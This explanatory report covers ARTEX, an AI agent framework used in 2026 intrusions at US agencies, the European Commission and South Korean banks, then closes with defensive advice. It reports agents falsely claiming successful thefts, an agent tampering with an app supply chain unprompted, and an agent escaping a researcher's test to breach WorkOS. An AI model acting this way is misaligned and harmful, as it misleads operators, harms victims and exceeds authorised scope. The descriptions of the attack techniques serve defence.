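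The New York Times broke the story on 24 November, when Volz, Pager and Barnes reported in *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* that hackers had got into a system used by the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. A later version, retold in Tehran Times' *CIA and two other spy agencies hacked, unclassified data exposed*, added the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images and maps.

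There is little doubt that the breach happened. Republic World's *US Intelligence Agency Under Attack* reports that CNN had four sources for it, and *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI* (Starks, 2026) reports that CyberScoop confirmed it separately. An ODNI official told CNN that the breach had not disrupted "critical capabilities or classified systems".

Analysts use the system for open-source intelligence, which is drawn from material that anyone can see or buy. (The term is unrelated to open-source software such as ARTEX.) Such systems can hold social media posts, satellite images and commercial data sets. Some of the commercial data is highly revealing, especially when combined with other data.

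The analysts' searches may be more sensitive than the material they were searching. Ben Bernstein of Huntress said that the searches could reveal US intelligence priorities and blind spots, according to International Business Times UK's *CIA Hack Exposes System Used by US Spies To Track Social Media*. For example, anyone can buy satellite images of a foreign shipyard, but if analysts suddenly started looking them up, that country's government could learn from the searches that the United States was watching the shipyard. The government might then move secret work to another shipyard that nobody had searched for.

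No official has said whether the hackers saw any searches, what they took, or how they got in. The system was probably easier to reach than most spy agency systems. WSOC-TV (2026), citing The Washington Post, reports that classified networks generally have no connection to the internet, but analysts need outside websites to collect open-source material.

### How strong is the evidence that ARTEX was used?

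Some people who spoke to The New York Times in November said the hackers were believed to have used ARTEX. Nextgov, a news site that covers government technology, reported the same belief, according to International Business Times UK's *CIA Hack Linked to AI Tool the FBI Warned About* (2026). The two reports may not be independent, because both outlets could have spoken to the same officials.

Neither report explains how investigators recognised ARTEX. Finding its database on a server the hackers had used would be close to conclusive, but fast, varied requests could also have come from another AI attack framework.

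Official documents don't settle the question. The FBI's alert of 13 November did not connect ARTEX to the breach, as Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm* points out. Microsoft named its six groups the day after the breach became public, but did not link any of them to the breach.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect US government networks, came closest to official confirmation. On 30 November, it said it had responded to "numerous incidents" involving ARTEX and similar tools at federal civilian agencies and other organisations, according to IANS's *China-linked hackers likely breached CIA, FBI systems with AI tool*. CISA's statement makes the claim about the spy agencies more plausible, but it didn't name any victims or say which country was responsible.

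On 4 December, The New York Times reported that officials believed hackers linked to China had most likely used ARTEX in several breaches of government networks. *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (Constantin, 2026) adds that SpyCloud, a Texas security company, gave the newspaper research based on a server that the hackers appeared to rent. Such a server could provide much better evidence than an official's unexplained belief.

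It is more likely than not that the hackers used ARTEX. Several officials appear to believe they did, and the software was widely used at the time. But the officials said only "most likely", and headlines that state it as fact omit that qualification.

### Other US incidents in November

Several other government systems had problems in the same month, and some coverage runs them together.

CNN reported that hackers had broken into the FBI's National Crime Information Center, a nationwide database that police forces use to share information about suspects, warrants and fugitives. President Donald Trump appeared to confirm this on 21 November. Two of CNN's sources said the spy agencies' breach did not seem to be related, according to WSOC-TV. Hackers linked to China were later suspected of using ARTEX in both breaches. That doesn't necessarily contradict the sources, since two groups, or one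 group in two separate operations, could have used it.

The Agriculture Department discovered its own incident in the week before the spy agencies' breach became public, and some of its internal applications went offline. The Daily Beast's *CIA Spooks Hit by Mystery Hack in New Cyber Breach* says the hackers had got into a system that processes payments to farmers. Some officials and experts told The New York Times in December that hackers linked to China had probably used ARTEX there too.

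Nextgov also reported an ARTEX intrusion at the Pentagon's Cyber Defense Command. One source described the intrusion as low-impact. It is unclear whether it was connected to the others.

The technology outages of mid-November were separate from the breach. The National Security Agency's internal classified network was down for days, and the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights nationwide. Officials said neither was a cyberattack and traced the grounding to problems with router maintenance. Some outages may be indirectly linked to AI, though not to ARTEX or China, because AI tools are finding software flaws that organisations then have to fix in a hurry, and rushed fixes can cause outages.

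### Does the use of ARTEX point to China?

In November, investigators did not know who had broken into the spy agencies' system. Outlook India's *CIA Hacked* reports that two people told The New York Times that some early signs, including the use of ARTEX, had raised suspicions of China. Early information reported by CNN also suggested that the attack might have come from China, but did not show whether the Chinese government was involved.

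Suspicion of China grew over the next two weeks. Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026) reports that by 4 December, officials were "quite confident" that hackers linked to China had broken into the system. Bloomberg also reported growing suspicion in early December, but noted that US agencies had not officially confirmed it.

ARTEX's author is Chinese, and Chinese state-linked groups use it. Dakota Cary, who studies Chinese hacking at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told The New York Times that China's security services are "often some of the first hackers" to use a better tool.

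By November, though, North Korean groups and criminals were using ARTEX too. iAfrica reports that South Korean police arrested seven suspected members of a gang that had attacked more than 90 organisations and stolen about 8.2 million records, mostly with ARTEX. The nationality of a public tool's author is weak evidence of who is using it. Investigators who find Cobalt Strike, an American product, on a network don't conclude from it that the hackers are American, for example.

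Analysts are sometimes cautious even about clues far more specific than the use of a program that thousands of people have copied. The Hacker News reports that the British security company Sophos found the same encryption key in several versions of a malicious program but said this was not enough to conclude that one group had made them all.

#### A worked example

How strongly the use of ARTEX would point to China depends on how much more often Chinese state hackers use it than other hackers do. Nobody has published figures for this, so all the numbers in this example are invented.

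Suppose an investigator initially sees a 50 percent chance that Chinese state hackers were behind an intrusion. Suppose also that 30 percent of Chinese state intrusions involve ARTEX, compared with 20 percent of all others. Out of 200 intrusions, Chinese state hackers would be behind 100, and 30 of those would involve ARTEX, as would 20 of the other 100. Chinese state hackers would therefore be responsible for 30 of the 50 ARTEX cases, so finding ARTEX would raise the investigator's estimate only from 50 to 60 percent.

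This is an application of Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating a probability when new evidence arrives. The result depends on the initial estimate and on the ratio between the two rates of use:

| Initial estimate | Chinese state intrusions with ARTEX | Other intrusions with ARTEX | Estimate after finding ARTEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 20% | 60% |
| 50% | 30% | 2% | 94% |
| 80% | 30% | 20% | 86% |
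| 20% | 30% | 20% | 27% |

The 94 percent result would fit a private tool that hardly anyone outside Chinese state groups had, which ARTEX never was.

The investigator may also be unsure whether the hackers used ARTEX. If there is an 80 percent chance that they did, the first estimate rises to only about 57 percent.

According to Inquisitr, the New York Post called the use of ARTEX in all three attacks, on the CIA, the FBI and the Agriculture Department, a major sign of Chinese involvement. With the invented rates above, three independent cases would raise an even chance to about 77 percent. But if one group carried out all three attacks, it probably chose its software once and kept using it. The second and third attacks would then add almost no evidence, and the estimate would stay close to 60 percent.

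#### Better reasons to suspect China

China's record is a stronger reason to suspect it than the software is. In August 2026, the US government said a private Chinese company had run a hacking network that broke into the Federal Reserve, the Senate, NASA and other bodies. The FBI said the hackers sold stolen information to China's intelligence services, according to Semafor's *US blames Chinese company for NASA, DOJ hacks* (2026).

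That case also shows how much more the government can publish when it is ready to blame someone. CTV News' *US says Chinese hackers hit hospitals, NASA, Senate and more* describes a sworn statement in which an FBI agent said the hacking ran from 2018 to 2026. The statement supported the seizure of three internet domains. The government has published nothing comparable about the November breaches.

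LB.ua's *NYT* (2026) reports that American security specialists have pointed to two further signs of China's involvement: the hours when the hackers were active and the networks they chose. Working hours can suggest a time zone, but China shares its time zone with several other places, and criminals in China keep the same hours as spies. ARTEX's agents can also work while the operator is asleep, so the times when a person gave them orders would be better evidence than the times of the attacks.

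The choice of targets is stronger evidence of a foreign government's involvement for the spy agencies than for the Agriculture Department. A record of what American analysts are looking for would be valuable to a foreign government and hard for an ordinary criminal to sell, whereas a system that pays farmers could attract either. The targets are weaker evidence if the hackers were trying every system they could reach. The New York Times said it was unclear whether the activity went beyond the opportunistic probing seen in the past.

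Officials and experts also found it unusual that so many attacks succeeded in different places at once, and suggested that AI had made it easier for Chinese hackers to break in, according to Hindustan Times' *China-linked hackers likely breached US agencies like FBI and CIA, using AI*. But AI helps other hackers too, so the number of breaches is better evidence of automation than of Chinese involvement.

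Officials may have secret evidence, such as intercepted messages, that would justify their confidence. The evidence they have made public makes China a reasonable suspect, but it doesn't show whether a state agency, a contractor or an independent criminal carried out the attacks. Liu Chang, a spokesman for China's embassy in Washington, rejected the accusation as politically motivated disinformation.

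### The European Commission breach

The European Commission, the EU's executive branch, detected an intruder in its networks on 22 October and acknowledged the attack publicly on 19 November.

The attack affected Sysper, the staff system for pay, leave and working hours, and MyPMO, which handles medical reimbursements. Staff could not enter salary information or time off, but they still got paid, according to TechRadar's *European Commission says it was hacked by attackers using AI tools*. The Commission took several applications offline as a precaution, so the length of the disruption doesn't show how much damage the hackers did. On 23 November, two commissioners told staff to expect more interruptions while technicians installed updates.

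The only theft the Commission has confirmed is from EU Academy, a public website with courses on EU policy. The hackers took users' names and email addresses, but the Commission has not said how many people were affected. Playtech.ro's *Comisia Europeană confirmă furtul de date personale în urma unui atac cibernetic* (2026) reports that the Commission had found no evidence of a breach affecting the data of all its staff and had received no ransom demand. TechCentral.ie's *Hunt for European Commission HR systems hackers continues* reports that the staff systems are separate from the main document servers.

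IT Masters Mag's *Comisión Europea confirma ciberataque asistido por AI* (2026) reports that EU Academy will stay closed until 14 January 2027 while the Commission rebuilds it. Users will have to register again and will lose their course records. A spokesperson did not say whether the attack was the reason for the closure.

The public evidence that ARTEX was used is better for the European Commission breach than for the American one. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said on the record that the attackers had used an "AI-assisted tool". CERT-EU, which oversees the digital security of the EU institutions, had written on 4 November that it was "highly likely" that attackers had used ARTEX against at least one of the bodies it protects. Associated Press' *European Commission warns EU Academy users of data leak after AI-driven cyberattack* (2026) notes that CERT-EU did not confirm an attack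 on the Commission. TechRadar therefore slightly overstates the evidence when it cites CERT-EU as saying that the Commission's attackers used ARTEX, though that is the natural reading of Regnier's and CERT-EU's statements together.

The case against China is weaker. Two sources told Euronews that the Commission suspected a China-backed group that staff called "Panda". The suspicion was based on the sophistication of the attack and the use of ARTEX, according to Antena 3's *Hackerii „Panda”, susținuți de China, suspectați că se află în spatele atacului*.

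One of these two reasons weakens the other, because ARTEX lets people with little skill carry out complex attacks. Once investigators know that hackers used it, a sophisticated attack is weaker evidence of a skilled state group. The sources also said that the hackers seemed to be testing how far they could get into the Commission's networks, not pursuing particular people or systems. A spy agency, a criminal or someone trying out a new tool might do that.

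The code name doesn't identify the group either. CrowdStrike uses "Panda" for Chinese groups in general, so the Commission's "Panda" is not necessarily Vapor Panda. The Commission detected the intruder five days after Vapor Panda began its ARTEX campaign, but Storm-0940 and others were also using ARTEX that month.

The News International's *China-linked hackers suspected in major EU Commission cyberattack* calls this the third China-linked attack on the Commission in 2026. Antena 3 reports only that other Chinese groups are suspected of the two earlier attacks, and that nobody has officially attributed either one. Regnier said on 23 November that the Commission would not name a culprit until its investigation was over.

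## How much does ARTEX change what attackers can do?

ARTEX's main effect is to let one person or a small group target hundreds of organisations at once for very little money. It is less clear that it makes attacks faster, because some criminals were already about as fast without it. ARTEX probably also helps people with little skill, but the best evidence for that comes from other AI tools.

### Speed

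The published timings cover different parts of an attack. The last two rows of this table describe attacks from before ARTEX came out.

| Part of the attack | Time | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 27 actions in a cloud account | 23 seconds | ARTEX agents |
| Searching GitHub for secrets to taking data from Azure Key Vault | 5 minutes | An ARTEX agent |
| Captured account to deep system access | 15 minutes | Users of ARTEX or a similar framework |
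| First targeting to privileged access | Under 3 hours, in several cases | Storm-0940 |
| First captured machine to the next one | 29 minutes on average, 27 seconds at best | Criminal groups in 2025 |
| Taking over an account to stealing data | Under 5 minutes | A criminal group in early 2026 |

The 2025 figures come from CrowdStrike, as reported in Express Computer's *2026 Crowdstrike global threat report* (2026). In one 2025 attack, the hackers began copying data within four minutes of getting in. The early 2026 case involved a gang that CrowdStrike calls Snarky Spider, according to Investing News Network's *CrowdStrike 2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026). So ARTEX's five-minute theft was fast but not unprecedented. But CrowdStrike thinks AI had already sped up some of these earlier attacks, so they aren't evidence of what people can do without AI.

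The figure of under three hours is harder to judge. It starts when the attackers first target an organisation and so includes the time they spend finding a way in, whereas CrowdStrike's average of 29 minutes starts only after attackers have found one. No one has published a typical time for skilled people to carry out all the steps that Storm-0940 did.

The closest comparison is an attack investigated by Unit 42, the research team of the American security company Palo Alto Networks. IT Brew's *CrowdStrike CEO* reports that an AI framework, which Unit 42 did not name, exploited 50 flaws and attack paths in one organisation within ten hours. Sam Rubin, a senior vice president at Unit 42, estimated that people would have needed "a couple of weeks". Two weeks is about 34 times as long as ten hours, but only about eight times as long if it is counted as 80 working hours. Much of the advantage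 therefore comes from agents running around the clock. Pplware's *O que é o Artex?* (2026) makes the same point about ARTEX, whose agents also run at night and on weekends.

### Scale

Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike said that a person hacking by hand typically enters up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500 in the Vapor Panda campaign, according to The Vanguard USA. That is about 37 times as many.

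The number of commands is a poor measure of results, because a skilled person may need one command where an agent tries 20 variations. Storm-0940's password spraying produced more than 151,000 failed sign-ins and no successful ones. The number of organisations attacked is more informative. One ARTEX controller attacked more than 200 in 11 days for Vapor Panda.

CrowdStrike also counts attacks run by AI agents. It saw about 45 in September 2026 and 126 in October, although October wasn't over when it gave the figure. The count covers all AI agents, not just ARTEX, and includes only attacks that CrowdStrike noticed. Some of the rise may come from analysts learning what to look for after the first ARTEX reports. CrowdStrike can't be counting each targeted organisation as a separate attack, because Vapor Panda's October targets alone would exceed the total. Two months are too few to establish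 a trend, but the increase fits Infrawatch's finding that the number of ARTEX servers rose sharply in early November.

### Skill: the South Korean bank attacks

The FBI says ARTEX lets people "with minimal technical expertise" run complex attacks on many targets at once. The attacks on South Korean financial firms in autumn 2026 are the best-documented test of that claim, because the suspected attacker, probably one person in China who was after money, left detailed records online.

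The firms began reporting data thefts on 1 October, and seven had done so within days: Hyundai Capital, two savings banks (Welcome and Yegaram), Busan Bank, and three of the country's largest commercial banks (Shinhan, KB Kookmin and Hana). The thefts affected more than 67,000 people, according to The Korea Times' *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses* (2026). The stolen data included names, contact details, national identity numbers, incomes and loan limits. President Lee Jae Myung ordered an investigation on 4 October.

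The number of affected customers varied widely by firm. Shinhan reported about 25,000, KB Kookmin 119 and Hana 89, according to The Korea Times' *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (2026). If those counts and the total are right, the other four firms together account for about 42,000. Two more banks, Woori and NH NongHyup, detected attempts but confirmed no thefts.

Accounts differ on whether the attacker took payment data. Bot Mutiny's *Hacker Used ARTEX AI and Claude Agents to Target South Korean Banks* (2026), which relays a report by the security news site BleepingComputer, says the attacks exposed credit card information and caused some outages. The head of South Korea's financial regulator said there was no sign of a leak of data directly usable for unauthorised payments. Both could be true if the card information was incomplete.

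#### How the attacker got in

The attacker avoided the banks' core networks and repeatedly probed systems used by employees, contractors and loan agents. The attacker got into one bank through a website where brokers check the progress of loan applications, and into another through a mobile system for staff. Shinhan, KB Kookmin and Hana had together spent nearly 124 billion won (about $92 million) on information security the year before, but these side systems had weaker protection.

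The attacker probably also used credential stuffing, which means trying usernames and passwords stolen from one service on another, where people may have reused them. A script can do this without AI, so ARTEX probably helped mainly by finding and testing many neglected systems quickly.

The Paypers' *ARTEX agentic tool used in attacks on Korean banks* (2026) reports that the attacker used a server in Hong Kong as the main base and a second server to run ARTEX with DeepSeek v4.1-flash, a cheap Chinese model that the attacker probably reached through a reseller. The attacker also used nine proxy addresses, which hide where traffic comes from, and a file of instructions in Chinese for a language model on how to conduct a penetration test.

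The attacker also used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can run other companies' models. CrowdStrike found that some of the sessions used GLM-5.3, made by the Chinese company Zhipu AI, and Grok 4.6. *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026) describes the hacker as using ARTEX and Claude, but it isn't clear which model ran the remaining sessions, so the case doesn't show how much Anthropic's models helped.

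#### What the case shows about skill

The records suggest that the attacker was careless and had no clear plan. The attacker's folders were open to anyone on the internet for about seven weeks before CrowdStrike published its findings. According to Bot Mutiny, the records contain no specific plan for making money. The attacker did ask where hackers usually sell stolen Korean data and which Korean Telegram groups trade in it.

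In another session, the user entered personal details and asked for a résumé that presented the results of the campaign. CrowdStrike thinks the details are probably the attacker's but can't prove it.

Lim Jong-in, a professor of information security at Korea University, said human hackers would need weeks or months to plan and carry out attacks on this scale. If he is right, ARTEX let one person do what would previously have taken a team or much more time. But this is his estimate, and nobody has compared the case with a similar one done by hand.

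The case is weaker evidence that ARTEX can replace skill. Someone who leaves folders open may still be good at breaking into websites, and this attacker knew enough to run two servers, several models and a set of proxies. CrowdStrike has also not confirmed how many firms this person attacked, though the same internet addresses appeared in several of the break-ins.

#### Other evidence about unskilled attackers

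Mynavi News' *AIエージェントを攻撃に使う4つの脅威アクターの実態とは* (2026) summarises stronger evidence from CrowdStrike's study of four other attackers who used AI agents between May and August 2026. The least skilled, who had limited knowledge of security, gave Claude Code 819 ready-made sets of instructions from public collections and broke into government and private systems. ARTEX played no reported part, but it offers similar help in a single package.

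Freedom Bunker reports that Storm-3358, the criminal group based in Cambodia, has used ARTEX against banks and other financial firms since October. Microsoft has published no details of victims or losses, so the campaign shows that criminals find ARTEX worth using, but not how much skill they need.

More skilled attackers still seem to get better results from ARTEX. Vapor Panda's operator supplied old leaked keys and gave precise orders at important moments, and the group got into government networks. Another attacker let ARTEX work almost alone for four days and earned nothing.

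### Cost

Language model companies charge by the token, a piece of text that is often a word or part of one. CrowdStrike found that ARTEX's planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens during a single Vapor Panda intrusion. The number is so large partly because ARTEX sends the model background with every request, so the model rereads much of the same text.

Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026) provides a way to estimate the price. Ten badly configured ARTEX servers had exposed their full databases, which let the company's researchers read the operators' orders and the agents' work. One operation used about 36 billion tokens, and Check Point put the cost at $700 to $1,500 at DeepSeek's official prices. Applying the same average price to Vapor Panda's intrusion gives:

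- **Low estimate:** $700 ÷ 36,000 million tokens = $0.019 per million. For 1,400 million tokens, that is about $27.
- **High estimate:** $1,500 ÷ 36,000 million tokens = $0.042 per million. For 1,400 million tokens, that is about $58.

An average this low probably includes a discount for repeated text, which suppliers can process more cheaply. If, for illustration, 90 percent of the text was repeated and the supplier charged a tenth of the full price for that part, every 100 tokens would cost as much as 19 at full price. Without the discount, the bill would be about 5.3 times as high, or roughly $140 to $310. Even that would be small for a state espionage group.

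The estimate leaves out the cost of the text that the models wrote, the work of the agents that carried out the attack, and the second commercial model that Vapor Panda used, which CrowdStrike couldn't identify. The attackers also had to pay for servers and the operator's time. But some attackers pay nothing for their models because they use stolen access keys, as Amazon observed.

#### What the money buys

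The operation that used 36 billion tokens targeted ten businesses that help people install unofficial iPhone apps. The operator wanted their code-signing certificates, which make an iPhone accept an app as approved. Spider's Web's *Program sam szuka otwartych drzwi w internecie* (2026) reports that two ARTEX consoles worked on this from 14 to 29 October and took more than 300 certificates and their passwords. The agents then tested them, and only three certificates were usable. The models therefore cost about $230 to $500 per usable certificate.

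In another campaign, an operator told the agents to steal cryptocurrency and gave them 292 targets. The agents exchanged 400,791 messages, reported 230 findings and got into some databases, but the operator made no money. Some agents reported successful thefts because a website had returned the word "success", although the operator's wallet was empty. The campaign used 167.5 million tokens, which would cost about $3 to $7 at the same average price.

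Because failed attacks cost so little, it becomes worth attacking targets that would not justify a person's time. An ARTEX operator who earns nothing from 292 targets in four days has lost a few dollars rather than four days of work, and can try another list the next day.

### The case that ARTEX changes little

#### No new techniques

Microsoft found that ARTEX uses existing tools and methods. Mandiant, Google's incident response company, agrees that the underlying techniques have not changed. None of the published ARTEX cases contradicts this. Even the clever attack on a pharmaceutical company combined two known types of flaw.

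But familiar techniques are enough to break into many organisations. If one person was behind all the thefts, the South Korean attacker got into seven firms' systems without using any method new to the banks. Sometimes a company is safe from a known technique only because nobody has had time to try it there, and ARTEX removes some of that protection.

The argument also applies more to ARTEX than to AI in general. In May 2026, Google reported an attack program that used a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about, according to The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit*. Google believes criminals developed the program with AI. They planned to use it against many targets, but Google stopped them first. ARTEX was not yet public at the time. However, its users can connect it to newer models, so they may not always be limited to known flaws.

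#### People still direct the attacks

Google's Rohit Nambiar has seen no evidence of hacking without human involvement, and the operator's orders in the Vapor Panda transcripts support this view.

However, Check Point's databases show that some operators do little. During the two-week search for certificates, the operator mostly asked about progress and which target was closest to being breached. In the cryptocurrency campaign, the agents worked without further orders once they had their goals, according to IT-Online. Spider's Web adds that the operator let the agents look for new victims after the first attempts made no money.

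During that campaign, an agent also attacked a supply chain on its own initiative. It found cloud keys, exposed by an unprotected API, that let it change the files a cryptocurrency service used to distribute its iPhone app. The agent worked out that it could tamper with the app and changed a file to prove it. Someone later restored the original, and there is no evidence that the attacker profited.

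The agents' clearest success with almost no human help was against 13 websites that trade accounts for Chinese mobile games. After one instruction, the agents worked for about five days and collected more than 190,000 sets of login data for the game Honor of Kings. About 3.3 percent of a tested sample still worked, which would mean about 6,000 usable sets in all. The targets were easy because some sites kept login data in files that anyone could access over the internet.

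A person chose the goal each time, so these cases don't refute Nambiar. But they show that a person may not need to do much else against weak targets.

#### Old keys and unpatched flaws

Many ARTEX attacks succeeded because of weak or known passwords and missing multi-factor authentication, as UA.News' *More than 800 exposed systems with Artex tool found online* reports. Mandiant blames stolen credentials and unpatched systems. The Greek government body attacked by Vapor Panda had probably not changed its keys for four years.

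Organisations already know how to fix problems such as old keys that still work, which is the best reason not to treat ARTEX as unstoppable. The software may still help attackers considerably, because its agents can try old keys on far more organisations than a person has time for.

Attackers were already exploiting flaws quickly before ARTEX appeared. In the first half of 2026, when someone published working attack code for a flaw, 88 percent of the exploitation CrowdStrike saw came within 48 hours. ARTEX may have continued this trend.

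### Earlier and similar AI attacks

Hackers had used an AI framework in this way before ARTEX. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people making four to six important decisions per campaign. Claude's reports sometimes listed passwords that didn't work, much like the ARTEX agents' reports of thefts that hadn't happened.

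Vapor Panda used ARTEX to attack about seven times as many organisations as an earlier group had attacked with Claude a year before. A more important difference is that ARTEX users can switch to another company's model if one company blocks them. The earlier group depended on Claude, so Anthropic could see what it was doing and stop it by closing its accounts.

Two free tools had also connected language models to hacking software by 2025. One of them, HexStrike AI, links models to more than 150 security tools. iTnews reports that people on criminal forums claimed in 2025 to have used it against flaws in Citrix NetScaler, a remote-access device, within hours of their disclosure. Such claims are weak evidence, but Google's investigators have since found attackers using HexStrike in break-ins.

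The other tool, Villager, came from a Chinese project called Cyberspike and used a DeepSeek model. People downloaded it more than 10,000 times after its release in July 2025, according to ITPro's *This DeepSeek-powered pen testing tool could be a Cobalt Strike successor*. Researchers and curious programmers could also have downloaded the free software, although the headline attributes all the downloads to hackers.

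An agent's speed can vary greatly between stages of an attack, as a case involving CyberStrikeAI, another open-source framework, shows. Help Net Security describes an attack on educational institutions in Africa and Latin America that the Russian security company Kaspersky investigated. The hackers broke in by hand, explored for about a day and then did nothing for two weeks. Once they installed the agent, it secured its access and examined the first machine within two minutes, then spent about five hours mapping the network. A few days later, the agent spread to other machines, collected passwords and copied a database in less than an hour. The attack took three to four days from the agent's installation to control of the network's administrator accounts.

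Hackers can also build a framework themselves. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes an attacker who broke into an organisation's cloud systems, then built a framework there from an AI coding chatbot and written instructions. The framework stole thousands of credentials in under six hours, fixing its own errors and changing internet addresses without an operator.

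| Tool | Documented use | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, 2025 | About 30 targets, few break-ins | Made four to six important decisions per campaign |
| Chatbot framework, 2026 | Thousands of credentials in under six hours | Broke in and wrote the instructions |
| CyberStrikeAI, 2026 | Administrator accounts in three to four days | Broke in by hand, then installed the agent |
| ARTEX, 2026 | More than 200 targets in 11 days | Chose targets and stepped in at decision points |

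These cases suggest that attackers would have automated more of their work even without ARTEX. ARTEX gave them a free system that works with almost any model, so they did not have to build their own.

### How far can models carry an attack alone?

In July 2026, Check Point reported an experiment modelled on research by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The most advanced models completed five-step attacks without human help, according to IT-Online's *The collapse of scarcity due to AI has changed cybersecurity forever* (2026). This shows that models can connect the stages of an attack, but not how often they would succeed against a company whose staff are watching for intruders and can cut off their access.

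In the WorkOS accident, an ARTEX agent escaped a researcher's test and broke into a real company without anyone choosing the target or directing the break-in. WorkOS later acknowledged security failings that had led to the breach and delayed its detection, so this attack too succeeded against a poorly defended system.

Attackers don't always use the most advanced models, so the lag of some months between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones may not give defenders time to prepare. On the ten servers Check Point examined, the model that attackers used most came from DeepSeek's cheap Flash family. The FBI says attackers like these models because they are capable enough, cost little and don't seem to refuse requests that present an attack as a penetration test.

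Operators had set up American models on only three of the ten servers. Check Point saw only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 refuse to help, and the operator using it then switched to more permissive Chinese models. The lag may still protect well-defended organisations, where a stronger model could find a way in that a weaker one misses. It offers less protection to a firm with an old password on a forgotten website, because the models attackers already use can find it.

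## How can defenders detect and stop attacks run with ARTEX?

Defenders can recognise ARTEX mainly by how its agents behave. Ordinary precautions, such as replacing old keys, would have stopped or slowed many of its known attacks. Responding in time is harder, because the agents can finish an attack before anyone decides what to do about the alarm.

### Why behaviour is a better sign than fixed markers

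A fixed marker is a detail that stays the same from one attack to the next, such as a label in the software's requests. @IT (2026) describes two labels that ARTEX sends by default. One starts with "artex-enrich" and appears when the software collects web page titles. The other starts with "norma" and comes from its built-in tool for fetching pages. CrowdStrike also recommends looking for cloud roles whose names begin with "artx", according to National Law Review (2026).

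Searching for these markers is quick, and a match is strong evidence of ARTEX. But anyone with a copy of the code can change the labels, so a search that finds nothing is very weak evidence that ARTEX is absent. The search also misses similar frameworks such as PentAGI and Cairn. Infrawatch has tracked 10,848 services running frameworks of this kind on 8,105 machines, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. Blocking an attacker's internet address doesn't work for long, since the agents can switch to another.

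The behaviour of an attack is harder to change because it comes from how ARTEX works. Several agents act at once, each tries variations of a technique, and more agents join as soon as one succeeds. A log of the attack therefore shows many different requests within seconds, rapid retries, and sudden jumps from one stage to the next.

For example, a customer of an online shop might open 20 pages in ten minutes. ARTEX's agents might request 200 pages in ten seconds, many of which don't exist, and send a dozen versions of the same attack to the search box. If one worked, the agents might start running commands on the shop's server moments later. A conventional scanner can send requests just as fast, so moving quickly from a successful test to the next stage is better evidence of an AI agent than the volume of requests alone.

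ARTEX's agents are also easy to spot on a machine they have broken into. @IT reports that they use common download and remote-connection tools to install software that gives the attacker control. A web server program rarely has a reason to start such a tool, so defenders can set an alert for when it does.

All of this depends on having logs, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises organisations to keep for a wide range of systems. It also advises removing useful details from the error messages that outsiders see, because the agents read those messages to plan their next step. For example, "Sign-in failed" gives an agent less information than "No user has that name".

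### Prevention in the order of an attack

The NCSC says these frameworks mostly succeed through simple weaknesses, such as default or leaked passwords and badly configured systems. Organisations can fix these before an attack, though CISA cautions that no single defence is enough (Help Net Security, *ARTEX, Cairn and friends*, 2026).

#### Fewer systems on the internet

Defenders can protect internal tools from an agent by blocking access to them from the internet. WorkOS did this for all its internally developed tools after a researcher's ARTEX agent broke into one of the company's sales applications, Help Net Security reports. If it had done so earlier, the agent could not have reached the application from outside.

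Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, calls for "defensive minimalism", which means removing every feature, connection and long-lived password that people don't need for their work. Roth argues that skilled attackers used to be scarce and focused on valuable targets, so obscure systems attracted only simple scans. Agents cost little enough to run that attackers can use them to examine those systems closely too, including old APIs and archived copies of a website.

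Some systems have to stay online, such as the website where a bank's brokers check loan applications. An attacker used such a site to get into a South Korean bank. The bank could admit only known partners and limit how many requests each can send. The NCSC recommends setting these limits for each account, access key and signed-in session, so the limits still work when an attacker changes internet address.

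Owners of websites that accept files from the public should also check who can upload files and what the server does with them. Storm-3358 looked for upload functions that required no sign-in and used them to enter systems, according to Kiến Thức's *Hacker dùng AI miễn phí nhắm vào ngân hàng Đông Nam Á*.

#### Secrets out of public code

Since August 2026, attackers have used ARTEX to search GitHub for leaked secrets and enter the Azure and Microsoft 365 tenants of the secrets' owners. In one case, they stole data within five minutes.

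Developers can prevent this by keeping secrets out of public code. If a secret leaks, they have to cancel and replace it, because GitHub keeps earlier versions of the code, and other people may have copied them, even if the secret is deleted from the latest version. Software that checks code for secrets before publication is more useful than a search afterwards, because theft follows discovery within minutes and a person may not react in time.

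CrowdStrike advises organisations to replace keys after any suspected leak, including keys in old backups and exported staff directories. Replacing them would have blocked the first step of Vapor Panda's attack on a Greek government body, which relied on keys from a 2022 file. Organisations should also delete keys that nobody uses, since the attack at Barracuda began with an unused key.

#### Strong sign-in and account lockout

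Account lockout has the clearest measured result of these measures. Tom's Hardware reports that it blocked almost 98 percent of Storm-0940's password guesses and that none of the rest succeeded. However, lockout can also keep an account's real owner out during the attack.

It is much less useful against credential stuffing, which the attacker probably used against the South Korean banks, because an attacker who already has the right password may need only one attempt. Multi-factor authentication can stop that attempt. CISA recommends a phishing-resistant form, such as a physical security key. The key works only with the genuine website, and people can't type its secret into a fake one.

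To secure the sign-in system, CrowdStrike recommends verifying the digital signature on every statement of identity. This would have blocked the agent's first way into the pharmaceutical company that Vapor Panda attacked.

#### Minimal rights for outside applications

The attackers in the ConnectWise attack signed in as applications, so stronger sign-ins for staff would not have stopped them. Customers can limit the damage from such an attack by giving each application only the permissions it needs. The Teams application that made itself Global Administrator, for example, could not have done so without permission to assign roles.

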